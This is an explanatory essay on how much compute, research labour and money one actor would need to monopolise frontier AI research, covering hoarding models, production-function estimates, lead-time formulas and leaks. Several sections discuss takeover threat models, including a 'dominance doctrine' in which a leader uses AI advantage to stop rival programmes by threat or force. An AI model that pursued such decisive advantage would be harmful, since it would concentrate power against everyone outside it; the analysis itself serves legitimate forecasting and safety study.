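# How much physical and economic power a monopoly on frontier AI research would require

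## What a monopoly on frontier AI research would be

Frontier AI research is work that produces AI models more capable than any that existed before. A small number of companies do most of it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ideas move between them through published papers, departing staff and imitation. Under a research monopoly, one actor would produce nearly all new progress at the frontier, and nobody else could use the results without its consent. Forecasts of how advanced AI will arrive differ a good deal depending on whether a single company could get into that position, or only a large state, or no one at all. The disagreement is partly about how much one developer would have to own for the rest of the world's AI research to stop mattering.

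Frontier AI research requires compute, researchers, data, electricity and money. Compute, the computing capacity of AI chips, is used to run experiments, train models and run them after training. Researchers choose experiments and interpret the results, and they increasingly share this work with AI models. The models learn from data, mostly text, code and images. Electricity limits how many chips can run, and money buys more of the other inputs, though not always quickly. The *required share* is the fraction of the world's research resources that an actor needs to gain and keep a research monopoly.

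The denominator of that fraction can grow, because a chip that answers customers' questions adds little to the frontier until its owner moves it to research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project with a small share of the world's relevant talent can still put more effort into its own system than all outsiders put into that system, because the outsiders are busy with other things. He also expected success to draw in more effort on both sides, as investors back the project and other powers try to compete. A leader that planned around today's research effort would therefore probably underestimate what it needs.

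### Three thresholds

Discussions of AI dominance often conflate three conditions: having more resources than any single rival, having more than all rivals combined, and having enough power to stop rivals from doing the research at all. Suppose one developer holds 30% of the world's research resources and seven rivals hold 10% each. The leader has three times the resources of any single rival, but the rivals together hold 70%. These figures don't show whether the leader could shut any of them down.

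How much the 30% is worth depends on whether projects share their results. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a toy model of this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Each project innovates at its own rate, chooses whether to publish or hoard its innovations, and can use its own hoard plus whatever is public. In the example, assume that output is proportional to resources and that no two projects find the same thing, so the leader makes 30 innovations a year and each rival makes 10.

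| What the projects do | Innovations the leader gains per year | Innovations each rival gains per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All publish | 100 | 100 |
| All keep their results secret | 30 | 10 |
| Rivals publish, the leader does not | 100 | 70 |
| Rivals share only with one another | 30 | 70 |

Kokotajlo was answering the objection that no single project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. If rivals publish and the leader does not, the leader can pull ahead by 30 innovations a year with well under half the resources, without out-innovating them. Its lead grows, but it does not have a research monopoly, because the rivals still produce 70% of new innovations and the leader depends on reading their work. If the rivals share their work only with each other, the leader falls behind unless it produces more than half of all innovations.

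The leader looks much stronger if we instead assume that all projects make the same discoveries in the same order and keep them secret. Suppose the leader makes 30 discoveries a year and each rival makes 10. After one year, a rival needs two more years to reach the leader's current position; after two years, it needs four. The leader has already made every discovery its rivals make, so it accounts for all the world's frontier progress with 30% of the resources. If the rivals pool their work, however, they move ahead of the leader. Even a leader with 51% of the resources would be only about two weeks ahead of a pool with 49% after the first year.

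The required share depends on what rivals do. It can be a little above the largest rival's share if everyone works alone and in secret on the same problems, and well above half if the others cooperate. Real research falls somewhere between these cases, with some work duplicated and some results leaked. Kokotajlo thought a closed coalition would be hard to build, and that a successful one would be another project, which could itself become dominant.

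Share of compute does not measure the power to stop rivals. A company with 60% of the world's research chips has no authority to close a competitor's laboratory, but a government without a frontier model may be able to close one on its territory by decree.

### Market dominance and decisive advantage

A research monopoly is also different from a monopoly on selling AI. A firm could supply most of the world's chatbots and coding tools using published methods, with its strength coming from its customers, brand and data centres. A research monopolist might sell very little. Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that projects would rarely struggle to decide whether to sell their technology or hoard it, because one option would usually be plainly better. Her example was a lone inventor of writing, who would have gained little by keeping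 it for a private bid for power. Selling brings in money for more compute but can also give rivals something to copy.

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is more extreme than a research monopoly. Bostrom used the term for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A research monopoly might lead to a DSA, but showing that it would requires further argument. Grace pointed out that the copies of an AI could outproduce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a DSA, because different parties across society might control different copies and use them for their own ends, as has happened with most technologies.

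By Bostrom's dates, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for 49 months, but it did not come to rule the world in that time. Whether it could have is less clear. One reader in Grace's discussion thought that an early strike on Soviet cities, with quick resupply, might have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it.

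### A small project or the whole economy

In late 2008, before today's language models existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how large a winning project must be on a blog they shared. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their exchange. "Foom" was slang for an AI that abruptly improves itself and far surpasses everyone else. The more general term is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

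Yudkowsky thought a small project could outrun the world, partly because, as he argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the world applies less thinking power to research than its population suggests. Seven billion people, with 10^14 synapses each firing 100 times a second, perform about 10^26 operations per second, which no project of the time could match. But few people are scientists, their work overlaps, they exchange ideas slowly through speech, and their brains did not evolve for science. Garry Kasparov held his own at chess against Deep Blue, which examined vastly more moves a second than he could, yet a later program far surpassed him while running on only 2.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky suspected that a "moderately well-funded project" could buy as much thinking power as civilisation effectively applies to the relevant problems. He did not estimate how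 much that was after allowing for these limits, so this part of his case rests on intuition.

The other part concerned whether progress spreads. Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge does not keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. By his account, China was growing at about 8% a year against Australia's 3% because it could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. An AI project could pull ahead in the same way if its code were useless to other projects, if it published little, and if each improvement it made to itself led to more than one further improvement. A lead of seven days could then become very large. Yudkowsky expected something like this, mainly because he thought an AI would gain a great deal from improving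 itself, though he acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing.

Hanson thought progress comes from the whole economy. *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If a few large ones remain, the team that finds the first might use it to find the next and pull far ahead. Hanson thought large ones were rare, because studies of innovation attribute most value to many small improvements. Intelligence also covers nearly every mental task, so he thought it should need a great many insights. He added that AI's successes had mostly come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He expected future systems to owe their abilities far more to accumulated knowledge and computing power than to clever design, and thought a tiny team would not take over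 the world in a few weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote in a note for Grace's reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

Hanson has mostly been right about the inputs. Today's leading models learned from a vast body of human writing and run on vast numbers of chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, recalled in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a decade or two ago people commonly discussed a small team reaching superintelligence within weeks on very little compute. But Hanson's premise doesn't fully support his conclusion. If ability comes from knowledge and computing power, a rich team can buy its way to the front, and Hanson was arguing against a tiny one. Yudkowsky thought that even in a world where progress would normally spread, a project might end up alone at the top if it had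 a large enough advantage in funding, computing resources and smart researchers. The required share is a measure of how large that advantage must be.

### The gap between leader and followers

Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project has almost certainly finished before the next one begins. If it lasts many years, several projects go through it together and none need be far ahead. If its length is somewhere in between, either could happen.

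Copying narrows the gap, but Bostrom doubted that it always does. A follower a few months behind can learn from what the leader does, but one several years behind may lack the equipment and background to understand it. A leader far enough ahead might also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

To estimate typical gaps, he looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century. The second power trailed by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Six state programmes from a single rivalry are weak evidence about companies writing software, and spies and public information often helped the trailing power. Still, these cases suggest that a gap of months to a few years is ordinary.

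Such a gap can be enough if progress speeds up along the way. Bostrom defined a crossover, the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the outside world together:

$$O_{\text{system}} > O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

Here *O* stands for the quality-weighted effort each puts into improving the system. After the crossover, the number of human researchers matters less and the chips available to run the AI matter more. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. When the leader finishes in month 12, the rival is still three months short of its own crossover. The lead is still six months, but the difference in ability has become enormous. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and Kokotajlo put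 the chance of some project getting the opportunity to gain one at 30% or more, even if AI merely repeated the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

### Outspending and excluding

An actor can raise its share of research by adding to its own resources or by taking away other people's. Researchers who write about AI dominance often expect an actor to do the first and then the second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which a small lead widens once AI automates AI research, the widening lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, and the holder then stops all other AI programmes by threat or force. An actor can also exclude rivals before it has such an advantage. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project in their territory that they believed to be close to takeoff,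 and thought a powerful state might steal, buy or destroy projects abroad.

Outspending rivals takes far more resources than shutting them down. Take the developer with 30% again, and suppose that producing nearly all frontier progress requires 90% of research resources. If its seven rivals keep everything they have, it must grow to 21 times its present size. If it can shut down six of them, its share rises to 75% without buying any chips, and shutting down the seventh takes it past 90%. A fixed chip supply combines the two routes, because every chip the leader buys is one that a rival goes without, so tripling its holdings is enough to reach 90%. Outspending rivals is therefore far cheaper while chips are scarce, provided the leader can outbid them.

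## How a larger share of compute turns into faster research

To speed up research with more chips, a developer has to divert them from serving customers, find researchers or AI models that can use them well, and avoid running the same experiment twice. It loses some of the advantage at each step, so a developer with five times a rival's chips may do research only about twice as fast.

### What a laboratory does with its chips

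AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas, usually on models much smaller than the one the developer plans to release. A final training run produces the released model. Inference means running a finished model, mostly to answer users. Developers also use research compute for generating synthetic training data and for models they never release.

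Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. About $500 million of the R&D money went to the final runs of released models. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

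The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year. But the conclusion holds even with the highest figure in each range, which would put the cost of GPT-4.5 at about $1.2 billion, a quarter of the R&D total.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, versus 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often when jobs fail or wait in a queue.

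Serving users takes a growing share of OpenAI's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024, R&D had taken almost three quarters of compute spending. If spending is a fair guide to chip use, OpenAI's research compute grew a little under threefold in 2025, compared with fourfold for its total compute.

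A company's share of the world's AI chips is therefore a poor guide to its share of research. A developer with 30% of the chips that spends half of them on research does no more research than one with 20% that spends three quarters. The bigger company could roughly double its research compute by turning customers away, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. Outsiders also have compute they could move to research, since frontier developers use a minority of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. And some research compute doesn't go towards more capable models. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic put 6% of its R&D compute into safety work during one week of July 2026.

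### The research production function

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs become output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote one for AI research:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of a developer's algorithms and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves. *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, and *F* combines the two into effective research effort. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work.

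For *F*, Whitfill and Wu used a form with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity. Doubling both inputs always doubles *F*, but the effect of doubling only one depends on σ.

The elasticity σ measures how easily a laboratory can use more of one input to make up for less of the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and extra lorries are useless without extra drivers. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of either limits research however much the laboratory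 has of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the laboratory can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

Suppose two laboratories have the same staff, one has ten times the compute of the other, and compute and labour carry equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort of the laboratory with ten times the compute, relative to the other |
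| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the richer laboratory could do at most twice as much research as the other, even with unlimited chips. The same numbers apply to a laboratory with ten times the researchers and no extra chips.

Faster engineering also produces a less than proportional speedup in AI progress, for similar reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI tools that made engineers 1.6 times as fast made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

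All this changes if AI models can do the researchers' work, because labour then also comes from chips. Whitfill and Wu wrote total labour as

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where *H* is human labour, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the compute available for running AI researchers, and *c* is the compute that one of them needs. Once the second term is much larger than the first, a developer with five times the chips can have five times the AI researchers and five times the experiments. With equally good algorithms, it then does five times the research whatever the elasticity is. So a company that corners the chip market today may gain little from it if it can't hire enough people, but the same share should be worth more as AI takes over the work.

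The elasticity σ would still matter for a rival trying to catch up. A rival with fewer chips but better algorithms can run more AI researchers on those chips, but this makes up for the experiments it lacks the compute to run only if σ is high.

### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the past choices of four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do, which leads to a simple relation:

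$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. σ is high if companies greatly increased their compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to staff. Each company had its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within companies over time.

The data are rough. The headcounts include product and operations staff as well as researchers. Some of the wages come from company accounts, and the rest from job adverts and salary websites. No series for research compute existed, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

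This calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. Their reasoning was that as the best models get larger, a useful experiment also needs to be larger. They defined the number of near-frontier experiments as

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

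where *x* captures how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000. With *E* in place of *K*, the elasticity came out at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

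The same history produces both answers because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became far cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs, which is what we would expect if compute could replace researchers. The cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if their researchers couldn't do without them.

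It's hard to choose between the two versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed its estimate from 2.58 to about zero, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right. The experiments version depends heavily on the one-third assumption, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. The exact fraction doesn't matter much because a constant error cancels out, but if the fraction changed over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledged.

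Most of their checks reproduced the split. Using only data from DeepMind, where the wage data were best, they got 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89, just low enough to count as complements, so even the "substitutes" result depends on how one prices a chip. Both estimates rest on 27 observations and an assumed series for a main input, so neither deserves much weight in a forecast.

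In the experiments version, a would-be monopolist that has ten times a rival's research compute but also trains a model ten times larger can run no more near-frontier experiments than the rival. To benefit from its extra compute, it has to keep its models small relative to its research compute or get better at learning from small tests.

### Duplicated effort

Large research efforts also waste work, because people try the same ideas without knowing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent on research effort, λ, which it calls the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. The exponent is 1 if no work is wasted, and when it is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. At 0.5, for example, a laboratory needs four times the resources to go twice as fast.

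If a leader has 50% of the world's research compute and five rivals have 10% each, and all six work in secret with staff in proportion to their chips, the leader puts in five times the effort of any one rival. Its research then moves five times as fast as each rival's with an exponent of 1, and $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as fast with an exponent of 0.5. If the rivals pool everything and work as smoothly as a single company, they also have 50%, and the leader has no edge at any exponent.

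The calculation can also start from a desired speed and find the share a leader needs. To move *s* times as fast as each of five equal rivals, the leader needs $s^{1/\lambda}$ times each rival's resources.

| Leader's speed relative to each rival | Share needed if λ = 1 | Share needed if λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 29% | 44% |
| 5 times | 50% | 83% |
| 10 times | 67% | 95% |

A company might plausibly buy half the world's research compute, but buying 83% would be much harder. Whitfill and Wu left estimating λ to later work. λ may also differ between organisations, because a single company can keep a record of failed experiments for all its staff, while five secretive rivals will repeat each other's failures.

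The leader's extra speed again directly determines how far ahead it gets in time, whether or not ideas get harder to find. If everyone starts level and the leader works in secret for a year, each rival would need another four years to reach the point a leader five times as fast had reached by then, or another 14 or 15 months for a leader 2.2 times as fast.

### From a compute edge to a lead in time

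Laboratories do learn from one another, however, so it helps to look at the opposite extreme, where everyone has the same algorithms and the leader only has more chips. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A follower with half the leader's compute has half its effective compute, and trains a weaker model. As algorithms improve and the follower buys chips, its effective compute eventually reaches the level where the leader stands today. If the compute ratio is *R* and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, that takes *t* years, where $g^t = R$. Hence:

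$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{compute ratio})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth of effective compute})}$$

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates how fast AI software improves. It puts many tests of AI ability on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Epoch AI explains that the paper then combines the scores with data on training compute to separate gains from better software from gains from more compute. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means a developer can reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the compute a year later. Such estimates depend on which models are included. For example, if one model reached the frontier mainly by using more compute, the next efficient model looks like a huge advance.

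Fourfold annual growth in compute matches the growth of OpenAI's total in 2024 and 2025. Compute spending has risen about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Together, fourfold compute growth and sixfold software progress multiply effective compute by 24 a year.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lead from a 2-fold compute edge | Lead from a 10-fold compute edge |
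| --- | --- | --- |
| 6-fold (software alone) | 4.6 months | 15.4 months |
| 24-fold (software and compute) | 2.6 months | 8.7 months |

These leads are short given how many chips they require. A developer has to square its compute ratio to double its lead, so one with a tenfold edge would need a hundredfold edge. The lead in time also shrinks as the field speeds up, although the gap in effective compute between the two developers stays the same.

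The formula assumes that both developers use the same algorithms, put the same fraction of their chips into training, and add chips at the same rate. It also assumes that a model's ability depends only on effective compute and that growth is steady. The last assumption is only approximately true. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

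The most important of these assumptions is that algorithms are shared. Suppose that a leader has twice a rival's chips and staff, duplicates no work and keeps its discoveries secret for a year. The rival's own algorithms improve sixfold in that time, and neither side adds chips. The leader does two years of software work in one, so the rival ends up 12 months behind in algorithms and another 4.6 months behind because it has fewer chips, for a total of nearly 17 months. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, the total is under 10 months. The same twofold advantage can give a lead of anywhere from 2.6 months to well over a year, depending mainly on whether rivals can see the leader's discoveries.

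Estimates of the gap between the United States and China give a rough check on the formula. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports that IFP, a think tank, found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. IFP thought this alone should give a lead of about 13 months, which falls between the formula's 18.6 months with software progress alone and 10.5 months with compute growth as well. IFP also started from the historical relation between compute and ability, so this isn't an independent test. The observed gap is nearer seven months. IFP estimated that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models, and this would roughly account for the difference.

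The ratio should compare the compute that leading laboratories can use, which matters more to a laboratory's lead than what its country owns. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to trail by only three to six months even if America had five times the compute. It pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses.

### Cheap training runs and expensive research

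In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that seem to make compute less important. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to a Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thought that a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run.

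"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, noted in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. Nesov still halved an earlier estimate for one family of Claude models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth of training compute to 25,000.

Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A comparison of costs shows that both statements can be true. At the chip prices and utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assumed for the main phase of training, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $120 million to $560 million. By You's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so one such run would take between 1% and 6% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for inference, but a good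 deal pays for working out what to put into the run.

Finding a good method takes more compute than using it because researchers have to test many ideas, and most fail. If a developer ran 900 experiments, each with a hundredth of the compute of the final run, the experiments would together use nine times as much compute as that run. The final run would then make up 10% of the total, about the share that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. Developers also use compute to generate artificial data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

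OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a good example. On an index of ability that 机器之心 reproduced from Kaplan's article, GPT-4o scored 127, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had trained to predict text considerably better, scored 137. o3 was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but it scored 149 after much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that the final training of OpenAI's early reasoning models, including a preview of o3, used only 1% to 30% as much compute as the underlying model. A developer that already knew the training method could have gained more from it than from a much larger model, for less money, but OpenAI had to find the method first. The example also counts against the lead-time formula's assumption that ability depends on effective compute alone, unless every new training method is counted as an efficiency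 gain.

Research budgets have kept rising even when final training runs have shrunk. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thought that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The ratio of research to training compute therefore changes over time, although Whitfill and Wu had to hold it constant. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

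If final runs stay near 10^26 operations while research compute grows, every developer can run more near-frontier experiments, and the largest can run the most. In the experiments version of the production function, the number of these experiments limits progress. Keeping final runs small therefore makes a large share of research compute more useful for finding new methods, because the leader no longer has to use its extra compute to train ever larger models.

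They also make it easier to follow the leaders. A company that learns which ideas worked can skip most of the failed experiments and pay mainly for the final run. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Final runs are still expensive for a small company. At the lowest of these prices, one run of 10^26 operations would use nearly all of MiniMax's R&D compute spending for a year, $141 million.

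## How long a research lead lasts

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the leader's discoveries reach other people, because followers can skip the leader's failed experiments. Kokotajlo's toy model of hoarding and publishing is useful here, partly because he later found a serious mistake in the conclusion he drew from it.

### Ideas and clock time

In the improved version of the model, a project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. Kokotajlo left this feedback out of his 2019 version and thought adding it would make the leader pull away even faster.

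A research lead can grow in number of ideas while staying the same length in time. Suppose every project keeps all its ideas to itself and doubles its stock every year. The leader has 200 ideas and its rival has 100, so the rival is one year behind. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800. The leader is now 800 ideas ahead instead of 100, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

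He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had mistaken a growing lead in ideas for a growing lead in time. When the whole field speeds up, the leader's lead in time shrinks unless its lead in ideas grows just as fast. If a leader is 100 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, it is one year ahead. If the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader about five weeks ahead.

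Hoarding a few more ideas doesn't help much if most ideas are public. Kokotajlo considered a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public sources. Suppose such a leader starts 100 ideas ahead of its rival. In one year it gains 900 public ideas and 100 of its own, while the rival gains the same 900 and 50 of its own. The leader is then 150 ideas ahead, but the rival now needs only about eight weeks to make up the difference. Kokotajlo concluded that, for such a project, keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

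So the leader's share of new ideas matters a great deal. We can get a rough relation between share and lead by assuming that the world's stock of ideas doubles at a steady interval, that the leader has always found a fraction *s* of them and kept them secret, and that everyone else publishes. The leader can then use every idea, and the followers can use a fraction 1 − *s*. They reach the leader's current position once the total has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so

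$$\text{lead} = \log_2\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right) \times \text{doubling time}$$

| Share of new ideas the leader finds and hoards | Lead if ideas double every year | Lead if ideas double every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 5 days |
| 30% | 6 months | 16 days |
| 50% | 12 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 40 months | 3.3 months |

The calculation leaves out two effects. Followers will rediscover some of the hoarded ideas, which shortens the lead. A leader with more ideas to work with may also increase its share over time, which lengthens the lead.

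In the review, Kokotajlo still guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This 30% is a share of research, unlike his earlier 30%, which was a probability, and he didn't derive it from the model. He listed it among several loose ends, after admitting that the model seemed to conflict with his reading of history, in which rapid takeovers have happened many times and power has become more concentrated. He also imagined the company gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism, not war. The figure is therefore an intuition about power as much as about research, and it deserves little weight as an estimate of the required share.

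The correction may also hurt a leader less than it seems. One reader of the review suggested that power depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model based on this might be better. By that measure, a leader with 30% is half a doubling ahead whether a doubling takes a year or a month.

Secrets may also leak no faster in a takeoff than they do now. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that research moving 10 to 100 times faster wouldn't bring 10 to 100 times as many leaks, since the same kinds of people would work in the same kinds of institutions. If rivals get all their ideas from the leader and learn of each one six months late, they are six months behind at any pace of research, which means 50 ideas behind at 100 ideas a year and 500 behind at 1,000. Kokotajlo thought slow leaks would help a leader, but he wasn't sure they would help enough to offset the automatic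 shrinking of its lead.

### How followers catch up

Until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most AI laboratories shared their findings fairly freely. Korinek and Vipra note in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that fierce competition has since ended this norm, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. A leading company loses no sales by keeping its findings secret, so secrecy is its least expensive defence.

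It doesn't stop rivals from learning from the product. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics, using limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Once rivals know that something works, they can put effort into it with much less risk. A leader could hide this only by keeping the product off the market.

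Copying takes time even when the method is known. A follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working meanwhile. Leading laboratories can copy too, since they read the academic literature and can study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI doubted that copied innovations alone could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

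Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Korinek and Vipra observe that new entrants often have to hire from the market leaders at a premium. A leader can respond by paying more. Epoch AI put the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, versus $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Access to chips also attracts researchers, so a leader with more compute can keep its staff more easily. Paying 1,000 researchers an extra $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A rich leader can afford this, but it would have to keep nearly everyone, because a single departing researcher can describe an idea to a whole rival laboratory.

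Theft is harder to assess. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project does. But the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories after it got the designs, whereas someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) needs only the chips to run it. To prevent theft, a leader can give fewer people and machines access to the weights, but this will probably slow its own research. Selling the model widely makes theft harder to prevent, because the weights then have to be stored in more data centres.

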